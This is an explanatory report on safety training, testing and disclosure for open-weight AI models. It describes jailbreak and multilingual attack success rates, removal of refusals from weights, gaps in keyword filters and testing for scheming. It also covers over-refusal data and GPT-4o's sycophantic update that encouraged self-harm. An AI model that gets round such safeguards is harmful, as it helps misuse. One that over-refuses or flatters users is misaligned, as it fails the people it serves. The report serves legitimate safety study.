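# Safety work before open-weight AI releases, and the misuse risk from weak ones

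## What an open-weight release is, and which safeguards outlast it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it. Many of the safeguards that stop a commercial chatbot from helping a criminal run on the provider's servers, outside the weights, so people who download the model don't get them.

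People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of access. At the closed end, a company keeps a model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Other companies let the public use a model through an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests), and some also let customers fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples. In all these cases the company keeps the weights. An open-weight release lets people download them, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek did with its reasoning model R1. The BigScience project also released the data and training code for its model BLOOM, but under a licence that restricts use. A fully open model comes with the same materials and no such restrictions. Releasing the weights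 is the step that matters for misuse, because nobody needs the data or training code to run or alter a model. The data and code help outsiders understand the model and trace its faults.

Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can study the model's internals, which an API does not normally expose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites the independent safety research that R1's release made possible. A clinic can run a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. Small firms can build on work they could not have paid for, which gives the largest companies some competition. Open weights can also help defenders. After an intrusion in July 2026, staff at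 Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models, tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems.

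### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

OpenAI publishes a "system card" with its hosted models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it is called a model card because other people would build the systems around these open-weight models, so OpenAI could describe only the models. Safeguards also divide into model-level ones, which are trained into the weights and released with them, and system-level ones, which exist only where a provider runs the model.

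The main model-level safeguard is refusal training, a part of safety fine-tuning. It is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. Hosted services add other safeguards. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 family of models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, and the security company NeuralTrust lists several added layers in its summary of the system card. One classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer halfway. Another flags conversations about cyber or biological topics for a separate reasoning model, which can block the reply. OpenAI may also apply account-level checks, and it lets vetted security professionals and biologists apply for wider access.

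Those layers can block harmful answers that refusal training doesn't prevent. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the strongest model of the family occasionally included potentially hazardous biological information in its answers when the API-level safeguards were off. This was a well-funded developer's current model, so the gap in its refusal training is hard to attribute to carelessness.

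A hosted provider can also watch for patterns over time and act against users. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans. The ban total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which the company cut off the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other firms.

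A download changes each of these safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Acts on every request | Still present, though whoever holds the weights can train it away |
| Data filtering (keeping hazardous material out of training) | Limits what the model knows | Still present; a user has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Input and output filters | The provider decides when they run | Absent unless the person running the copy adds them |
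| Monitoring | The provider can see patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Cut off a known abuser | No account to ban |
| Withdrawal or repair | Takes effect for everyone | Slows new downloads; existing copies keep working |

Safety training and data filtering both continue to apply after an open-weight model is released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls safety training the only mitigation that does so. That is slightly too strong, even by the framework's own account. It also rates data filtering among the most durable defences, because a downloader cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

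### One request, hosted and local

DeepSeek runs R1 as a public service and also publishes its weights, so R1 can illustrate both ways of offering a model. Suppose someone asks R1 for help committing online fraud.

On the hosted service, R1's training may lead it to decline a harmful request. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second safeguard, a risk control system, in an appendix. After each exchange, software compares the user's words with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven written safety standards, one of which covers online fraud. V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the system decides whether to retract the exchange. A request that contains none of the keywords would apparently never reach this review. On a service that enforces rules against accounts, repeated attempts also leave a record,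 and the provider can block the user.

Now the same person downloads R1, or rents a machine big enough to run it, and types the same sentence. No keyword list filters it, V3 doesn't check the exchange, and DeepSeek has no log of it. R1 may still refuse, but the person can keep rewording the request or look for a derivative (a modified copy published by someone else) with the refusals already removed.

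DeepSeek tested its model with and without its risk control system. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of harm, 1,120 in all, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. The system cut unsafe answers by about two thirds, from 25.2% to 8.5%, and raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. Refusals rose by more than unsafe answers fell, so on balance the system also replaced some acceptable answers (about 5% of the total) with refusals.

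Then the testers added jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get a model to ignore its safety training. The bare model now answered unsafely 85.9% of the time, against 4.3% with the filters, mostly because the filtered service rejected nearly every prompt. These are one company's results from 2025, on questions it wrote itself, and a model with better safety training would hold up better without filters. Still, almost all of R1's resistance to a determined user came from the filters, which nobody can download. The scores for Claude and GPT-4o in the same tables include the effect of whatever external filters their providers run, so they are not directly comparable with the scores for bare R1.

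DeepSeek and OpenAI both tell businesses that deploy their open models to build their own protections, but neither can make them do it. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that under a DeepSeek policy of 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model on the website or through the API does not automatically allow the company to publish its weights. It also reports that DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with the service's protections switched off.

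### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and nobody could use the faulty one any more. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up there, OpenAI could only have published a corrected model and asked people to switch.

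In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. At least one commercial host, OctoAI, was already serving it to customers, according to its own account, *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

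The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Casual users may never look for a copy hosted elsewhere. The people who do look are more of a worry, and a takedown is only a small obstacle to them.

### Who makes these models, and what they control

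Large companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba publish open-weight models. So do younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and the image-model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Any firm that trains a model from scratch controls the whole process, though the younger firms have far less money to spend on each step. The firm chooses the training data and can filter it. It runs pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, and then the fine-tuning that shapes how the model behaves. It also decides what to test, how to release the model and what to write about it.

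Universities, non-profit groups and public projects also train models, generally smaller ones. These developers control the same stages. Examples include BigScience and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute on models trained without hazardous material. A group that runs no public service has no system-level safeguards, so any protection its model has must be in the weights from the start.

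Many more teams only fine-tune someone else's base model. They inherit its training data and everything it learned from them, and control only the training they add, their tests and their documentation. Large companies do this too. WizardLM-2 was Microsoft's fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral AI. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to make it safer, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Jackson (2025) reported in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* that the new version blocked nearly all of 14 common threats and stayed within 1% of the original's ability, but that its success rate against jailbreaks was only a little over 40%. "Safe" here meant meeting the Chinese government's standards, which include avoiding politically sensitive content.

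A team that later modifies the model can add protection that the original developer left out. It can also weaken protection by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse. After several rounds of modification by people in different countries, it becomes hard to say who should be held responsible for the result.

### Weak releases

A weak release is an open-weight release whose safety training, testing or documentation falls well short of what the model's capabilities require. A tiny model that sorts email can be released with almost no safety work and not count as weak, but the same neglect would be serious in a model that can plan a cyberattack. Inadequate safety training, testing and documentation are separate failings, though critics of a release often conflate them.

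One is a lack of safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1, found that the model gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and called this unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. The study did not test that explanation. It did find signs that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own figures, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, against 17.6% of V3's, both without filters. The two models were built from the same base model, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining.

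A lack of testing is a different fault, and WizardLM-2 is a clear example. Microsoft published the model's weights without testing it for toxicity. The model might have passed, but a developer who doesn't know whether a model is toxic cannot decide sensibly whether to publish it.

Lack of disclosure is the failing that outsiders notice first and the easiest to mistake for the other two. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card mentioned no safety evaluations. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called skipping such tests extremely irresponsible, but conceded that DeepSeek might have run them without publishing the results, and that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous anyway. Casper and colleagues similarly warn in their survey of developers' documents that a safeguard may exist even if the documents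 don't mention it.

Good disclosure is fairly specific. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form on which developers would record how many test prompts they used, whether a human or a model judged the answers, and on what date. They would also acknowledge that a model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to its derivatives. The date matters because it shows whether the testing happened before release, when a bad result could still have kept the weights private. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, but its safety report for the model includes benchmark scores that the company collected in April.

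## How a developer with a small budget trains and tests for safety

A developer has to do nearly all its safety work on an open-weight model before release, because it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Typically, the team first writes down what the model should refuse, then collects harmful prompts and similar-looking harmless ones. It trains the model on good answers, trains it again on comparisons between better and worse answers, and checks whether the model has become too cautious or lost other abilities. Then it runs standard tests, asks people to attack the model, and decides whether to publish.

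The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 is a good main example because its developers published their data, code and training recipes along with the weights. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the 8B and the 70B). *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes three stages of safety work: training the model to behave well in ordinary use, running standard benchmarks, and a manual evaluation that can block the release. The project as a whole was expensive, with an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). But safety training used very little of that, and a much poorer team that starts from someone else's base model could copy most of the steps.

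A richer developer can add outside testing. Four outside organisations tested Thinking Machines' Inkling, a far larger American model, before its release. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and came out on 15 July 2026, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

### Deciding what to refuse and collecting examples

Writing a policy takes staff time and almost no computing. Without one, the model picks up whatever rules the makers of its training data had in mind, and free datasets can be inconsistent. Xu and colleagues found that the public dataset Llama-Nemotron Safety contained refusals of harmless prompts and occasional harmful answers to dangerous ones. They had one open model rewrite the answers and another check them. The Apertus team published its policy as a charter of principles and also used the charter directly in training.

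Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. For chemical, radiological and similar weapons, the Apertus team assumed a moderately sophisticated person working at home. It therefore left out the making of biological and nuclear weapons, since such a person would struggle to get the equipment or materials, and this saved a lot of expert work. That choice is defensible for a medium-sized model that trails the frontier, but it would be a bad one for a model close to the frontier.

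The team then needs training prompts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. A model trained only on harmful prompts and refusals may learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming. For example, asking how to get heroin past customs is harmful, but asking the same about a jar of jam is not, so the model has to learn to respond to the item rather than to the word "customs".

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from a free dataset. A model replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless words. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Hiring native speakers to write such prompts is slow and expensive. Machine translation of finished prompts keeps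 the English examples, so it misses local extremist groups and slurs. Models also often refuse to translate harmful prompts, even for safety research, but blanking out the harmful words first mostly avoids this.

When native or fluent speakers of 11 languages checked a sample of the automated labels, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often still considered the softened or fictional version of a harmful question to be harmful. A team that relied on these labels would sometimes train its model to answer questions that call for caution, and would count some sensible refusals as mistakes.

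### Training on good answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a prompt and a good answer, and adjusts the weights so that this answer becomes more likely. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one example, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the good answer, which consists of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer's tokens before it. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The logarithm of a probability close to 1 is close to 0, so the loss is small when the model already gives each token of the good answer a high probability. In practice, training averages this loss over many examples. The sum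 runs only over the answer, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful prompt.

The training formula is the same for a maths solution and a refusal, so what the model learns about safety depends on which examples the team includes. Published recipes contain surprisingly few safety examples. In Apertus's training mixture, about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples, or 0.4%, are refusal-style safety examples.

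The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, provide a second estimate of the share of training data devoted to safety. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the SFT and preference steps, reproduces Olmo's list of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One public safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. So safety data makes up at least about 0.5% of Olmo 3's SFT examples and about 1.5% of its preference pairs.

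A small number of safety examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can greatly reduce unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers at each published stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time, and the chat version did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. SFT also teaches a model to behave like an assistant in general, so the safety examples may not account for the whole drop.

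Repeating a small dataset is no substitute for a bigger one. When the Apertus team mixed some assistant-style data into the end of pretraining, general benchmark scores improved. Repeating the same data five times raised those scores further but made the model less safe, because it had in effect memorised the few refusals in the data instead of learning when to refuse.

### Training on comparisons

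SFT gives the model answers to copy. Preference training gives it two answers to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. The usual method for teams without much money is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model. For one pair of answers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

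As before, $x$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the weights. The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model moves. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

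Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, a value the Apertus team used. The preferred answer is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful reply for its harmless twin, so the same method can correct a model that is too permissive or too cautious.

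Developers usually use another model to judge which answer is better. For Apertus 8B, the model in training wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed the training pair. One pass covered about 243,000 prompts.

DPO can undo earlier safety training. In the Olmo 3 study, it raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the chat and the reasoning versions. Reinforcement learning brought the rate on SORRY-Bench back down, but on another benchmark, AILuminate, the finished chat model still answered unsafely 9.8% of the time, about twice the 4.8% it had reached after SFT. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in OLMo 2, the previous generation. Training on 378,341 preference pairs, built from GPT-4o's grades of answers by 20 models, made the model comply with some harmful requests. Checking each possible fix meant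 repeating the entire DPO run, so the researchers followed up only one of the unwanted behaviours they had found. A small team would be at least as constrained. Running the safety tests after every stage, instead of only on the final model, is a cheap precaution.

Apertus has one more training stage, which uses the charter. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes feedback. Adding this feedback to the model's input changes the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, and training then moves the model towards those probabilities when it is given only the prompt. The team used 8,354 free safety prompts and found no measurable gain from adding more. The 8B model's score on the team's test of agreement with the charter rose from 56.8% to 66.7%. The team released the 70B model without this stage because its maths had got worse, and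 only later traced the problem to mismatched settings in the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Xu and colleagues measured it with the hard part of OR-Bench, a free set of alarming-looking prompts. The 8B model refused 3.6% of them after SFT, 7.6% after reinforcement learning, 79.0% after DPO, and 81.5% after the charter stage. The 70B model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. The jump after DPO is strange because the judge for that step scored answers only for helpfulness. Perhaps it scored refusals as more helpful whenever a prompt looked risky.

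The 81.5% overstates the problem somewhat. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so a perfect model would refuse those. If the same share holds for the hard part, and Apertus refuses all the harmful prompts, it still refuses about three quarters of the harmless ones. On their own matched pairs, the same model refused only 25% to 30% of the harmless prompts, and speakers doubted that all of those were harmless. None of these figures describes everyday use, where few prompts look alarming. They do show that an over-refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

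Developers often present over-refusal as a tradeoff for safety, and the size of that tradeoff varies a lot between models. Thinking Machines tested Inkling and eight other models on FORTRESS, a benchmark of adversarial prompts and harmless counterparts. Higher scores are better on both halves. Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the adversarial prompts but only 55.1% on the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and 98.1%, about 14 points lower than Claude on the adversarial prompts and 43 points higher on the harmless ones. Inkling scored 78.0% and 95.9%.

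Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Neuwinger and colleagues retrained the released Apertus 8B on their own prompts, using SFT followed by DPO. Refusals of harmless twins fell from 23.2% to 6.0%, and successful attacks fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. But scores also fell from 80.2% to 72.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 70.2% to 64.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Safety tests alone would not have revealed these drops. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning was too aggressive and that the general examples they mixed in were not good enough.

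### What a clean benchmark result rules out

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method of grading the answers, usually another model. Many are free, and running one takes little computing. The Apertus team used only three of its safety benchmarks to make decisions during alignment and held back the rest until the end. Holding benchmarks back costs nothing and makes the final scores more believable.

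Developers can now learn very little from easy safety benchmarks. On StrongREJECT, which contains plainly harmful requests, all nine models in the Inkling comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 98.6% on it but 36.0% on the adversarial half of FORTRESS. Similarly, Apertus 8B complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests on HarmBench but 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. Its combined failure rate was 26.5%, against 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size. A small model can therefore resist these attacks much better than Apertus does, though Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much Alibaba spent to achieve this.

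Suppose a developer runs $n$ harmful prompts and none of them succeeds. The true failure rate, $p$, could still be above zero. If each prompt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 30 clean results, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. With 300, it can rule out rates above about 1%.

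All this holds only for requests like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample of the requests that matter, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Neuwinger and colleagues ran 200 HarmBench requests in English on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model, and none succeeded. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.5%, but 13.7% of the requests succeeded when translated into other languages. Apertus 8B also had no failures in English. It failed on 1.9% of the translated requests, and on 24.6% once the researchers adapted them to local cultures and added jailbreak wording. Llama 3.3 70B, however, failed more often in English than in translation. A developer can't infer the rate for one kind of request from the rate for another, and has to test both.

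Thirty rewordings of one question are not thirty independent tests, but testing only one wording can miss failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled in the blanks of each prompt in only one way, they missed about half of the prompts that failed when filled in differently.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each of 300 different attempts has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. A low failure rate in testing may therefore not stop a patient person with a copy of the model on their own computer. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

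### People who attack the model

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, human testers can follow up on a half-answer, change their story or switch language. The Apertus team manually tested every release candidate in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Testers posed as users with innocent interests over several conversations. They asked about topics including weapons, military knowledge, sexual abuse, propaganda, hacking, health and private individuals. For sexual abuse, they used a benchmark based on Swiss Supreme Court cases, so they had clear examples of illegal conduct and didn't have to invent any.

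The candidates were weakest in Serbian, which the team included as a language with less training data. In Serbian they refused weapons requests less often, failed to correct some harmful health claims, and accepted a premise about a lawsuit that never happened. The team judged that none of these failures should block the release. For health and defamation, its reason was that Apertus still did better than other common open-weight models.

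Some of the tests had low pass marks. Apertus passed the propaganda test because free online detectors could recognise its text as machine-written. Most social media readers don't run posts through a detector, so the result is weak evidence about whether the propaganda would work. The team keeps its detailed criteria private because they could help malicious users, but offers its review report on request.

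Outside specialists had early access too. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the models' hacking ability and found it of limited use, well below that of other common open-weight models. Within the Swiss defence department, the Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory looked at chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. This was a publicly funded Swiss project, and a start-up or a group of volunteers probably couldn't get that kind of help. Separately, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the models a month before release to see whether they were ready to deploy. One firm found that a faulty setting let the 70B model keep writing after it sent a request to an outside tool and make up the tool's answer.

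Inkling's testing was broader. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of internal tests. One checked what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model uses tools. The last paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

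The company then gave four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for violations of its written policy, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers who looked for dangerous abilities found none that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models, and those who tested safeguards found them not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. But Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were framed as role-play or put indirectly, and the company advises businesses to add filters.

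### Testing without the refusals

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so a developer also has to know what the model can do without them. The Apertus team made abliterated copies of every release candidate, with the refusal behaviour removed from the weights, and gave outside testers access to them. The copies produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but in the cases the team examined, none contained enough information to build the weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The copies also gave no useful military information and were no more helpful with sexual abuse than abliterated models of the same size already available to download.

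Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions also performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Removing refusals exposes the capabilities a model already has, but an attacker could also train it to gain new ones, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields.

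### Deciding whether to release

The safety and security lead for Apertus wrote a recommendation, which the team considered alongside the full manual evaluation when deciding whether to release the models. A single risk that was both likely and severe could have stopped the release. The team approved both models, even though nearly a third of the human-written jailbreaks worked on the 8B. Xu and colleagues explain that the main protection against misuse is the models' limited capability, with alignment second. That is a reasonable argument for these two models, but the same refusal training will no longer be enough if the next Apertus is much better at chemistry or hacking.

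Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make dangerous abilities easier to use. It concluded that material extra risk was unlikely but did not publish the biology and hacking scores, so outsiders can't check the comparison behind the decision. Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

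The time available for testing affected both releases. When Inkling came out, Thinking Machines was still testing Inkling-Small and promised to release its weights once that work was complete. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 30 July, 15 days after Inkling. The Apertus team ran out of time to include a planned benchmark on how people relate to the model. It also withheld the results of its manual tests on suicide and self-harm because it couldn't guarantee that the tests measured the right thing.

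### What the work costs

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. The figures below come from the running times and processor counts that Xu and colleagues give, except for the last row, which is based on a VentureBeat article quoting Ai2. Ai2 trained its Olmo reasoning model for an extra 21 days on 224 processors. The comparison with Olmo is rough because the processors differ.

| Training step | Approximate GPU-hours |
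|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, continued pretraining | 225,000 |
| Apertus 70B, continued pretraining | 1,500,000 |
| Apertus 8B, SFT on all skills (estimated from its pretraining speed) | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| Apertus 8B, preference training | under 1,200 |
| Apertus 70B, second round of preference training | under 7,000 |
| Apertus 8B, charter stage | 260 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra reinforcement learning | 113,000 |

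The charter stage took two hours on 128 processors, about a thousandth of the computing used for the 8B's continued pretraining. Preference training took about half a percent as much computing as the continued pretraining, and it improved chat, maths and tool use as well as safety. A developer that can afford to train a model can afford these steps. Mistakes drive up the cost, since each one can mean another full run.

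Free material lowers the cost of several other steps. A small team can download harmful prompts, similar but harmless prompts, benchmarks such as HarmBench, and open classifiers such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard to grade the answers. It still has to check what it downloads, as the Apertus team found with its refusal data. Some human grading is also hard to avoid, because the grading model's mistakes affect the scores.

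Safety training and testing across many languages is getting cheaper, at least for text. Neuwinger and colleagues' free benchmark covers 60 languages, and training on their data improved safety almost as much in languages missing from the training set as in those it included. Human testing covers far fewer languages. Apertus 1.0, the model that Apertus 1.5 builds on, was trained on text in over 1,000 languages, but its manual evaluation covered five.

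Specialists remain expensive, and no free classifier can replace a biologist's judgement of whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, also needs participants, supervision and weeks of work. Neither Apertus's developers nor Thinking Machines describes running one, and neither gives the hours or fees for the expert testing they arranged.

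Long agent tests, in which a model works through a task with tools over many steps, are also costly, because they need a realistic and secure environment and each attempt can take hours. The Apertus team dropped tool-use tasks from its reinforcement learning because the servers that ran the tools couldn't keep up, and it didn't evaluate tool use over several turns. It says the models are not designed for such work, but people who download the weights can still build agents with them.

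## What developers disclose and what outside testers find

The developers of Apertus and Inkling wrote down much of what they did before release, but few others do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that most evaluation practices were built for closed models and miss the risks particular to open weights. They propose approaches that fit open weights better and check the families against four of them, numbered PE1 to PE4 (for "proportional evaluation"). One family met all four, and most met none.

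That is a poor result, but RAND published the standard in May 2026, after every family in the review had come out, so no developer could have set out to meet it. A family that met none of the four may still have gone through ordinary benchmarks and red-teaming. The review is good evidence that developers rarely evaluate open models in the ways that open release calls for, but not that they released most of them untested.

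### How many releases come with results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, ran a larger count that covers only Chinese companies. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that a reader could match to that model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The developers of the remaining 13 presumably mentioned safety without giving a result.

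Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes the method in more detail. SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's release date, licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted a result if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not if it was only a general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety.

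These rules lower the percentage. SemiAnalysis didn't extend a flagship's result to the other sizes and versions in its family, so a company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest scores one out of eight. The count also starts in 2021, before benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT existed, and it includes models whose weights the companies kept. The 3.6% figure is therefore not the share of current Chinese open-weight models with safety results. Nobody has published a figure for American developers under the same rules. SemiAnalysis warned against using its company percentages as a safety ranking, because companies name and number their versions differently.

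It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how sizes are counted.

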